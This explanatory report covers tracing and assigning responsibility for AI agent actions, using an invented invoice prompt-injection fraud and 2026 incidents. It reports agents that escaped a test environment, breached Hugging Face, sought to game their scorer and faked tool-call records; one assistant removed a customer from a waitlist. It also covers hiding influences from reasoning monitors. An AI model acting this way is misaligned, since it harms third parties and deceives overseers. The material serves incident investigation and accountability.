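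Separate ownership of logs helps when the person who runs one of them is dishonest. Sardianos and colleagues argue that no design can defeat that person from within the same organisation, but a design can make the false record conflict with someone else's. For example, if someone altered an account number in the company's log, it would no longer match the bank's.

Organisations will still be reluctant to open their systems to each other, so Sardianos and colleagues require that reconstruction work without revealing proprietary internals. A model supplier could, for instance, confirm which version of a model answered a request without disclosing how the model works. Such arrangements are still mostly plans. Surapani and colleagues found no deployment in the literature that met all seven of their requirements across several organisations, and they list matching audit records between organisations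 as an open problem.

The most valuable record about the thief is probably also the hardest for Dana's company to get. The bank that holds account 7731 should have a record of who opened it, or at least of whose identity documents that person used. Even if the company logged every action its agents took, it might still need the police to ask the bank for a name.

### Drawing the joined records as a graph

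A timeline is a poor way to store the result, because it puts Omar's approval next to whatever else happened at 14:31. A provenance graph stores the connections instead. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, has a standard vocabulary for such graphs called PROV. It has three kinds of node: entities, such as an invoice or an account number; activities, such as a payment; and agents, which in PROV can be people, organisations or software. The main relations would apply to Dana's case like this:

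| PROV relation | In Dana's case |
|---|---|
| used | The payment used the account number |
| wasGeneratedBy | Reader's summary was generated by the reading task |
| wasDerivedFrom | The summary was derived from the emailed invoice |
| wasAttributedTo | The summary was attributed to Reader |
| wasAssociatedWith | The payment was associated with Payer |
| wasInformedBy | The payment was informed by Omar's approval |
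| actedOnBehalfOf | Payer acted on behalf of Ledger, and Ledger on behalf of Dana |

Most of these relations trace information, while "acted on behalf of" traces authority. If several people share an agent, following this relation from agent to agent may not show which of them an action was for, so Surapani and colleagues go too far in saying that it "corresponds exactly" to the delegation chain and recovers the whole chain. Suppose the graph records that Payer acted for Ledger, and that Ledger acted for Dana and for her colleague Priya. Following the links from Payer leads to both women. PROV lets a developer attach a specific activity to the relation, and this optional detail is essential for a shared agent. The bare relation also doesn't record limits, so it can't show whether Dana's authority covered a payment to a new account.

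*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the vocabulary to AI agents. It records each prompt and response, each model call, the model's name, provider and settings, each tool the agent ran, and the data that went in and out. It puts all of this in the same graph as the ordinary software around the agent. If a tool relied on a model's answer, the graph links the two with "was informed by". A developer adds a short marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model, and the software captures the details automatically.

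They tried it on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each printed layer, a physics model predicts the consequences of several control choices, and an agent running on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice feeds into the next, so one invented or mistaken answer could spoil every later layer. Researchers can use the graph to ask which data led to a decision, what the decision affected and where an error began. An investigator would ask similar questions about Reader's account number.

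Souza and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. The live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and their software recorded only an identifier and a name for each agent. The relations they describe are mainly about data and tasks. These relations would help an investigator find the invoice, but a company would have to add the "acted on behalf of" links to find Dana.

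Surapani and colleagues describe another design, the Provenance-Centric Agentic System, which records what each step depended on while the step runs. It is meant to show what caused an action as well as what happened, and to let a company rerun or repair only the affected steps. The description is brief and includes no test results, so it does not show that the approach works. The Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems, which Uchibeke describes as a system for enforcing policies, has the same initials but is a different design.

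Many companies will have only a chronological log. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents software that rebuilds a graph of dependencies from such logs and lines up several runs so a person can compare them. In two collections of agent logs, the software recovered structure that wasn't visible in the raw sequence. No benchmark with the true dependencies exists, so it is hard to say how often the rebuilt links are right, and an investigator should mark them as inferred.

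In Palumbo and colleagues' graph, even a link recorded at the time means only that the earlier event may have influenced the later one. Sardianos and colleagues treat the text from each source as one unit, then check for overlapping words and similar meaning. They use these checks only to decide which sources to test. In their design, a claim about cause requires an experiment in which the investigator removes the source.

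### The payment case, solved twice

Suppose first that the investigator has only the bank's log and Dana's chat history. The bank's log shows that "svc-finance" sent £48,200 to account 7731. In the chat, Dana asks Ledger to pay one supplier's approved invoices, and Ledger later replies that it has paid £48,200. The amounts match and the times are close, so her request probably led to the payment.

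Very little else follows. The chat doesn't mention an account number, so Ledger might have invented the number, someone might have altered the supplier file, or a thief might have used the company's key while Ledger was running. Reader, Payer and Omar don't appear. A hurried investigator would start with Dana, the only person named.

Suppose the company kept a full record: the gateway's log, the trace, the approval with a copy of what the screen showed, the hand-overs with their source labels, and the email as Reader opened it.

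| Link | Bank's log and chat history | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's entry to Payer's tool call | Missing | Proved by the bank's reference number |
| Payer's call to Ledger's hand-over | Missing | Proved by the trace |
| Payment to Dana's request | Inferred from amount and time | Proved by the trace |
| Payment to Omar's approval | Missing | Proved by a reference in the payment record |
| Account number to the emailed invoice | Missing | Proved by the source label and an exact match |
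| Planted text to the agents' use of that number | Missing | Inferred, and open to testing |
| Email to the person who wrote the planted text | Missing | Missing |

Firm conclusions about the people involved require the full record. Dana started the task but didn't supply the account number. Omar approved a payment of £48,200 to the supplier, but his screen didn't show where the money would go. Without the copy of that screen, he would appear to have approved the theft.

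From the bank's log alone, the operator, Dana's company, could be the victim of a stolen key. The full record rules this out, because the call came from the company's own agent through its own gateway. It also shows that the gateway applied only the rule about a manager's approval, and that nothing compared the account with the supplier file.

Nothing in the bank's log or the chat suggests that someone planted an instruction. The full record contains the instruction's exact words and shows which email it came in, but doesn't identify its author. The thief could have faked the sender's address or broken into the supplier's real mailbox, in which case the next clue would be in the supplier's mail system.

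### Replaying the run

The full record shows that the agents received the planted text and then used the account number in it. One link is still inferred, that the instruction in the text caused them to use the number, and the investigator can test it. Reader might copy any account number it finds on an invoice, with or without an instruction. The company needs to know whether it does, because a filter for suspicious instructions would not stop Reader from copying a fraudulent number that came without one.

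Replay means giving the same agents the same material and seeing what they do. Sardianos and colleagues say this requires the model's exact version, its sampling settings, the random seed (the number that fixes its random choices) and every response the tools gave. During the replay, the software gives the agents those stored responses instead of contacting real services, so the £48,200 isn't sent again. The investigator would also need the agents' settings and memory as they stood that day.

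Companies that rent a model often can't control all of this, and the supplier may have retired the version the agent used. When a run can't be reproduced exactly, Sardianos and colleagues suggest repeating it many times and reporting the range of results.

A single replay proves little, whether or not the agents repeat the payment. If they pay the new account in 30% of runs, there is a 70% chance that they won't pay it in one replay. If they do pay it, the replay shows that they can make this payment, but not how often they do. If the investigator instead runs 20 replays and the agents pay account 7731 in 14 of them, the best estimate of the payment rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%.

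Replays can also diverge from the original run. If Reader requests the supplier file in a replay but didn't open it on the day, there is no stored response to return. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. An agent that detects signs of a test could treat the invoice more carefully than it did at 14:32.

### Changing one thing at a time

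A replay shows how often the harm recurs. To find its cause, the investigator repeats the replays with one thing removed and compares the results:

v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm without X)

Let X be the planted instruction. The investigator deletes that sentence, keeps the rest of the invoice, including the new number in its payment details, and runs another 20 replays. If none pays account 7731, the estimated effect is 0.7 − 0 = 0.7. The true rate could still be as high as about 16%, but that is far below 48%, so the instruction clearly mattered. If 13 of the 20 still paid the new account, the instruction would have made little difference, and the fault would lie in how the agents handle any account number on an invoice.

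The choice of what to remove matters. Deleting the whole invoice would also prevent the loss, but only by leaving the agents nothing to pay, as deleting an honest invoice would. Changing a value is often more informative than removing it. If the investigator replaces 7731 with a made-up number throughout the invoice and the payment follows the made-up number, the invoice controlled the destination.

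Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, use the same subtraction for people and organisations. They compare the chance of harm in the actual run with the chance if one party's decisions were removed, and concede that investigators can only approximate the result. They keep this causal contribution separate from what the party could have foreseen. Omar's contribution, for example, is large because the payment would have stopped without his approval, but nothing on his screen could have warned him about the account.

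Removing one thing at a time can miss a cause when a backup would have had the same effect. Suppose the thief sent two emails containing the same number, and Reader opened only the first. When the investigator removes that email, Reader opens the other and the money goes to the same place. The first email then seems to have had no effect, even though the number came from it.

Sardianos and colleagues deal with this by holding some events fixed as they actually happened. Reader didn't open the second email, so the investigator keeps it closed in the replay and removes the first. If the theft now fails, the first email was a cause. Sardianos and colleagues search for such combinations only up to a stated size, so a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out causes beyond that limit or clear anybody.

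A careful attacker could exploit backups on purpose by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering and propose a measure to expose it:

ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)) ÷ v(all agents)

Imagine two copies of Payer, either of which would make the payment if the other didn't. Removing one has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 1, so ρ = (1 − 0) ÷ 1 = 1, which means the harm came from the combination. Dana's agents form a chain, so removing any one of Ledger, Reader or Payer would stop the payment. Their individual effects add up to 3, so ρ = (1 − 3) ÷ 1 = −2. A value of zero or below means that individual agents could have prevented the harm. The measure is useful for identifying cases where single-agent tests will mislead. It doesn't show whether anyone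 arranged the backups deliberately, since engineers also install spare agents for reliability.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, but reading it does not replace these replays. Reader's reasoning might contain the line "the invoice gives updated bank details, so I will use those". This would be an excellent lead, because the investigator would know which document to open, but it would be much weaker as proof of what drove the action.

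For the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are old now, and the questions were exam-style rather than about payments. But as in Dana's case, text in the input changed what the model did, and the model's explanation usually left that text out.

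A company that upgrades its agents could get more capable agents but less informative explanations. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reduced monitorability, meaning that someone reading its reasoning is less likely to spot a problem. Sardianos and colleagues also cite research in which explanations became less reliable once training pressured the model to satisfy a monitor.

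Their design therefore stores an agent's reasoning as one more document and never draws a causal link from it. That seems right for a finding that might lead to someone losing their job. But the reasoning can still help the investigator. If it mentions the invoice, the investigator can check the claim by changing the invoice. If it doesn't, the invoice may still have played a part.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend interpretability tools to "ensure observability of and reasoning behind agent decisions". In research, interpretability usually means studying the calculations inside a model, which could in principle reveal an influence that the written reasoning omits. The agencies don't name any tools or say how accurate they need to be, and "ensure" is too strong a word. A company that rents its model usually can't inspect those calculations. Sardianos and colleagues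 would use scores from inside the model where they are available, but only to choose which inputs to test. The agencies also suggest flagging differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour, which is more practical because it needs only the log.

### Can software find the step that went wrong?

Replays are expensive and a long run may have hundreds of steps, so researchers have tried giving a language model the log of a failed task and asking it which agent was at fault and at which step.

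The Who&When benchmark (2025), the usual starting point for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, collects failures from 127 such systems. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Who&When tests three methods, in which a model reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly halves it to locate the error. The best method for identifying the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for identifying the step was right in 14.2%.

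Nian, Cao and colleagues included the same kind of task in their 2026 tests of hidden writing marks, and their best result was almost the same, at 54%. They were trying to recover lost names rather than find the best possible fault-finder, so this doesn't show that progress has stopped. Still, a tool that picks the wrong agent nearly half the time is useful only for deciding where to look first.

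A low score may partly reflect disagreement about what "responsible" means. In Dana's case, the loss would not have happened if Reader had ignored the new number, if Ledger had checked it against the supplier file, or if Payer had refused it. Under the benchmark's rule, Reader is responsible because it came first. An engineer might reasonably pick Payer, the last agent able to stop the payment. Sardianos and colleagues cite a study with human participants in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

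The benchmark's labels also have to name an agent. If the main fault was Omar's screen, no answer in that format would be right.

### Looking for causes in the whole system

For security incidents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which examines how the parts of a system interacted instead of looking for a single culprit. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for accidents in fields such as aviation, where a system can fail even when every part works as designed. The agencies say the risk from AI agents also often comes from interactions between models, people, safeguards and tools.

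A CAST analysis of Dana's case would start with the loss and the rule that should have prevented it, perhaps "the company pays only accounts it has verified". The analysts would then map the people and systems meant to enforce that rule, including the finance managers who wrote the payment policy, the gateway, the team that designed the approval screen, and Omar. For each, they would ask what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its behaviour made sense at the time.

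The answers soon involve people's decisions more than the agents. The screen's designers may have left out the account number to keep requests short, so that busy managers would read them. The finance managers may have assumed that the software compared accounts with the supplier file, while the engineers may have assumed that the approving manager did. Omar could see neither the account nor the email, so he had no reason to refuse. Each decision made sense to the person who made it, but together they meant that nobody checked the number.

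Finally, the analysts would look for weaknesses that affect the whole arrangement, such as poor communication between finance and engineering. They would then recommend changes, such as replacing Reader with a model that better resists planted text. Requiring a phone call to the supplier for any new account would also stop an attacker who fooled the better model.

CAST needs interviews, design documents and time, so a company is unlikely to use it for every failed tool call. It also depends on the analysts' judgement about where the system ends. They could include the supplier, the bank or the firm that sold the approval software, and a company investigating itself has an incentive to choose the boundary that suits it. CAST also doesn't assign each party a percentage of blame, so even if the analysts explained exactly how the number got past everyone, the company, the bank and the supplier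 could still disagree about who should bear the £48,200.

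## What have investigators reconstructed after real incidents?

Dana's case is invented, so every answer in it can be checked. After a real incident, investigators have only the surviving records and may not know whose agent was involved. Four cases from 2026 show how much these conditions vary. In the best documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and each company was already investigating its own part of the events before they realised the two were connected.

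### Two investigations of one attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents reached the internet through a flaw in an internal service and broke into Hugging Face, partly with credentials they found exposed online. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July.

Hugging Face, the first to notice the intrusion, wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had driven the attack from start to finish. The company didn't know which model was behind the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies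 say*. The credentials did little to help identify the attacker, because they belonged to Hugging Face users who had nothing to do with the attack.

Hugging Face could still work out much of what the agents had done. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's own timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from the agents' logs on a code sandbox, a separate environment for running programs. These are only the actions it could recover, so nobody can calculate what share of the attack they represent.

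Hugging Face used AI to read the logs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that commercial providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, so the company ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then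 realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

Two unrelated thieves can hold the same stolen credential, so that match alone was not proof. But in its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Together, the three matches made coincidence very unlikely.

The identification came nine days after the first confirmed access to Hugging Face's production systems, and it could easily have taken longer. The alert on 19 July came from a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have had that alert to prompt it to look. Hugging Face might eventually have followed the server name to OpenAI, but the name alone doesn't show whether the server's owner or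 an intruder was using it.

### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own report includes these:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
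- **27 June:** a monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

In June, responders correctly identified the source of the activity but let the test run. In early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance. More detailed logs would not have fixed this, because OpenAI already had the information but did not get it to the people who needed it. OpenAI took about eight weeks from the May warning to connect its agents to an attack on another company.

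OpenAI now runs software that monitors agents' written reasoning, and says the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what the software had to catch, and an alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test.

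The repairs in July may also have destroyed evidence. OpenAI told outside investigators that it had switched to a fresh copy of the service on 6 July, which erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI says in its report that it preserved the old system's storage, so a copy of the messages may survive. The outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

### What METR's investigators could see

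OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that studies the capabilities and risks of AI agents, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at roughly $400,000.

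OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. The questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, the removals didn't affect their conclusions. They also admit that, while drafting, they were aware that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators again. They stand by their findings, but the restrictions make the report weak evidence about OpenAI's own conduct.

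The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. The copy held 1.2 million entries, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could follow an idea from one agent to the next. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

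The first transcripts Wijk and colleagues received would have shown them much less of what happened. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew a random sample of messages, 15 of which were about Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to an author. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for agents that had used the main board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more.

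The investigators conclude that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. That is slightly overstated, because one untraced message in 100 is compatible with a true untraced share of about 5%. The method is still very useful, because the message board gave the investigators an independent list of events, which most companies lack.

The records had other faults:

- **Missing times:** the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. The investigators estimated when each action happened and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
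- **Missing activity:** technical resets erased parts of some transcripts, and others appear to end early. Overall, the investigators think they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- **Faked entries:** at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had tampered with. In one, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST".
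- **A late copy:** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. The investigators found no successful deletion but couldn't rule one out.

The faked entries that investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the software that scored ExploitGym, and there was little sign that they were trying to fool people. Subtler fakes could have gone unnoticed, even in a hash-chained log.

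Some agents invented a way to prove who had written a message. At least 19 published cryptographic keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could tie several messages to one self-chosen name, but nothing outside the board confirmed who was using that name. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had disguised it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents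 in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Nobody had told the agents to do this, and their instructions allowed them to attack only an assigned target, using one specified flaw. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Once agents reached the board, they also received requests from other agents and may have treated those requests as instructions.

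Wijk and colleagues trace the attack to tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject improperly obtained answers, so they looked for information about how the software worked. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so an investigator who knew only how OpenAI had set up the test would have struggled to explain the agents' behaviour.

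To estimate how common this motive was, the investigators took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label the reasons in their transcripts. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
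| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labelled the scoring software as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels in detail. OpenAI's report emphasises the search for solutions instead. The two explanations overlap, since an agent could use the record of another run to find an answer or to learn how the scoring worked. It seems well established that the agents were trying to pass the test, but less certain what they were looking for at Hugging Face.

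Stated reasoning can be misleading, so evidence from the agents' actions matters too. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which supports the idea that impossible tasks drove them there. The customer content they accessed is also consistent with this explanation. According to an account posted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, it consisted of only five datasets, which appeared to be connected to the tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

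The investigators couldn't rerun the attack with the impossible tasks removed because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model involved, a research model it never meant to release. This probably made the model safer to store, but it ruled out the most direct test of the investigators' explanation.

Wijk and colleagues don't know why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. They also don't know what, if anything, the agents did with administrator credentials they obtained on 13 July.

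The companies also revised their reports as evidence came in. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that one correction replaced a strong claim about answer keys with a more cautious statement about apparent connections. OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach reasonably argues that dated corrections are not a reporting failure, because they record what each organisation knew and when.

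### Longer delays: Medicare and Anthropic

An OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the access. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October. The Department of Home Affairs issued a mandatory direction to government bodies after the incident, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

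Here the operator discovered the access itself, but only six to eleven weeks later. It notified the government between ten days and almost six weeks after that, depending on when in August it made the discovery. By then, a service that keeps its logs for 90 days would have been six days from deleting the entries for 18 June.

Each side would also need the other's records. The portal's log could show which pages the agent opened and which account it used. OpenAI's transcript could show the agent's task and what it did with the information.

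Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. A developer can discover such incidents months later only if it keeps records of its evaluations and searches them.

What a developer finds also depends on how it searches. OpenAI's first selection of transcripts for METR missed about 70% of the relevant activity, even though OpenAI knew which attack it was looking for. A developer searching months of old runs for unknown incidents has a harder task. It can compare its agents' outside connections with the list of systems they were allowed to reach, without guessing what an agent might have written. An attacked organisation may also have logs of the intrusion, but it can't easily link them to a developer's test unless the developer comes forward.

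### When the user is known but the harm remains

In a much smaller incident reported in August 2026, an AI assistant booked gym classes in Australia further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had asked for a booking but hadn't explicitly approved these actions, and the assistant couldn't reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate described the case in a notice of 11 August, based on an ABC News report from the day before (ASD, 2026).

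The user was known, so nobody had to trace a server or compare stolen credentials. But identifying the user didn't put the other customer back on the list. To do that, the gym would need a record of the list before the change and would have to act before the class took place. After the class, it could only offer a place in another one.

The user's request explains why the agent was trying to book a class, but not why it removed someone else. ASD calls this kind of behaviour specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way the user didn't intend. An investigator would need the agent's instructions and tool calls to check that explanation, and the gym's booking log would probably contain neither.

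### How the cases compare

| Case | Who brought it to light | Who identified the operator or user | How long identification took | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence | 9 days from the first production access | Explaining why the agents attacked |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | 6 to 11 weeks | Preserving old evidence on both sides |
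| Anthropic's evaluations | Anthropic | Anthropic | Up to 4 months | Finding incidents in past runs |
| Gym booking | ABC News | No search needed | None | Undoing the harm |

An unknown operator was identified fastest when the victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack and published what it knew. When OpenAI found the credentials, it therefore knew whom to contact, and Hugging Face had evidence to compare. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, the developer discovered the incident, and identification took weeks or months. Four cases are too few to show that early disclosure usually speeds identification, but it clearly helped in the Hugging Face case.

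They are also an unrepresentative sample. Developers supplied much of the public evidence in three of them, and OpenAI controlled what METR's investigators could examine. The gym case became public through a single news report, which ASD's notice and GovTech Review's article both repeat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Both the table and METR's larger count leave out incidents that nobody has noticed or linked to an agent, so typical delays may be longer than those in the table.

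METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack or analyse its training data. With that access, they could have tested whether the agents still attacked when every task was solvable, and looked for the point in training where the behaviour began.

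## Who answers for the action once it has been reconstructed?

A full record of Dana's payment shows that the account number came from an emailed invoice and that nobody compared it with the supplier file, but someone still has to answer for the £48,200. People easily confuse four separate questions: which component caused the harm, who authorised the action, who could have prevented it, and who is legally liable.

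### Cause, authority, preventability and liability

| Party | Part in causing the loss | What they authorised | Could they have prevented it? | Legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Started the task | Payment of one supplier's approved invoices | Not realistically | Unlikely |
| Omar | Gave an approval the payment needed | £48,200 to the supplier | Only by asking for a number his screen left out | Doubtful on these facts |
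| The operator (Dana's company) | Ran agents and a gateway that let the payment through | Payer's use of "svc-finance" | Yes, by checking the account against the supplier file | Probably bears the loss unless it can recover the money |
| The model developer | Supplied a model that followed planted text | Nothing | Partly, by making the model more resistant | Depends on the contract and local law |
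| The attacker | Planted the text | Nothing, and had no authority to give | Yes, by not doing it | Liable for fraud, if anyone finds them |

The last column is only a rough guide because liability depends on the country and the contracts.

Replays can test which components caused the action. If they show that the planted text made Reader pass on the new number, the company knows what to fix. But Reader can't owe anyone money, so someone also has to ask which person or organisation was responsible for Reader, and whether they did anything wrong.

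Authority comes from the delegation chain and the approval. Surapani and colleagues treat the user as the source of legitimate authority but say the operator takes on operational responsibility. So Dana isn't responsible for running the agents safely just because she authorised the task. They also want people to be able to contest actions that an agent took on their authority. Dana could use the record of her request to show that she never asked for a payment to a new account.

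Whether a party could have prevented the action depends on what it knew, what it could change and how much effort that would have taken. The company held the supplier file and controlled the gateway, so it could have compared two account numbers with almost no effort. The model developer could have trained a more resistant model, but it could not have known the supplier's real account number.

A party can be liable without having been careless. Employers, for example, are usually liable for what their employees do at work. Liability can also be worthless in practice. The attacker owes the company £48,200 but may never be found, and the company probably still owes the supplier for the invoice.

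### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of the records in this case, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. These requirements probably wouldn't apply to Ledger, which pays suppliers' invoices, but they probably would if the company used a similar agent to filter job applicants.

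The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* defines alongside the logging rule. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that builds agents for its own use could be both.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
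|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and assign oversight to suitable people |

The Act requires traceability but lets the provider choose the design, which could be an ordinary database, a hash chain or a Merkle tree. The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The log must record events that help people identify risks or major changes, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such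 as recognising faces in a crowd, and those include the names of the people who verified the results. A high-risk payment agent could therefore have a compliant log that omits what the approver's screen displayed.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) takes the stricter view that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for compliance, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. Omar's screen is a good example. But the wording of Article 12 doesn't clearly support this view, so a company shouldn't assume that a regulator would agree.

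Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the providers' minimum under Article 12, but the duty is in Article 19. For deployers, the European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months would be too short if the supplier complained after seven. The deployer's duty covers only logs under its control, so it wouldn't cover records of Reader's prompts that only the model supplier held.

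According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse that output or stop the system safely. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

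A transfer is hard to reverse, so a manager needs the chance to stop it before the money leaves. Besanson's SARC design is meant to turn duties like Article 14's into checks that run while the agent works. When a decision needs a person, SARC sets a time limit for the answer based on how long the action can still be undone. In simulated purchasing tasks, SARC let through no action that broke a strict rule, provided the checks were exact. That result follows almost directly from the design, and Besanson says that SARC doesn't certify legal compliance.

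None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, came into force on 27 July and set new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, which the original Act would have covered from 2 August 2026;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by EU safety law.

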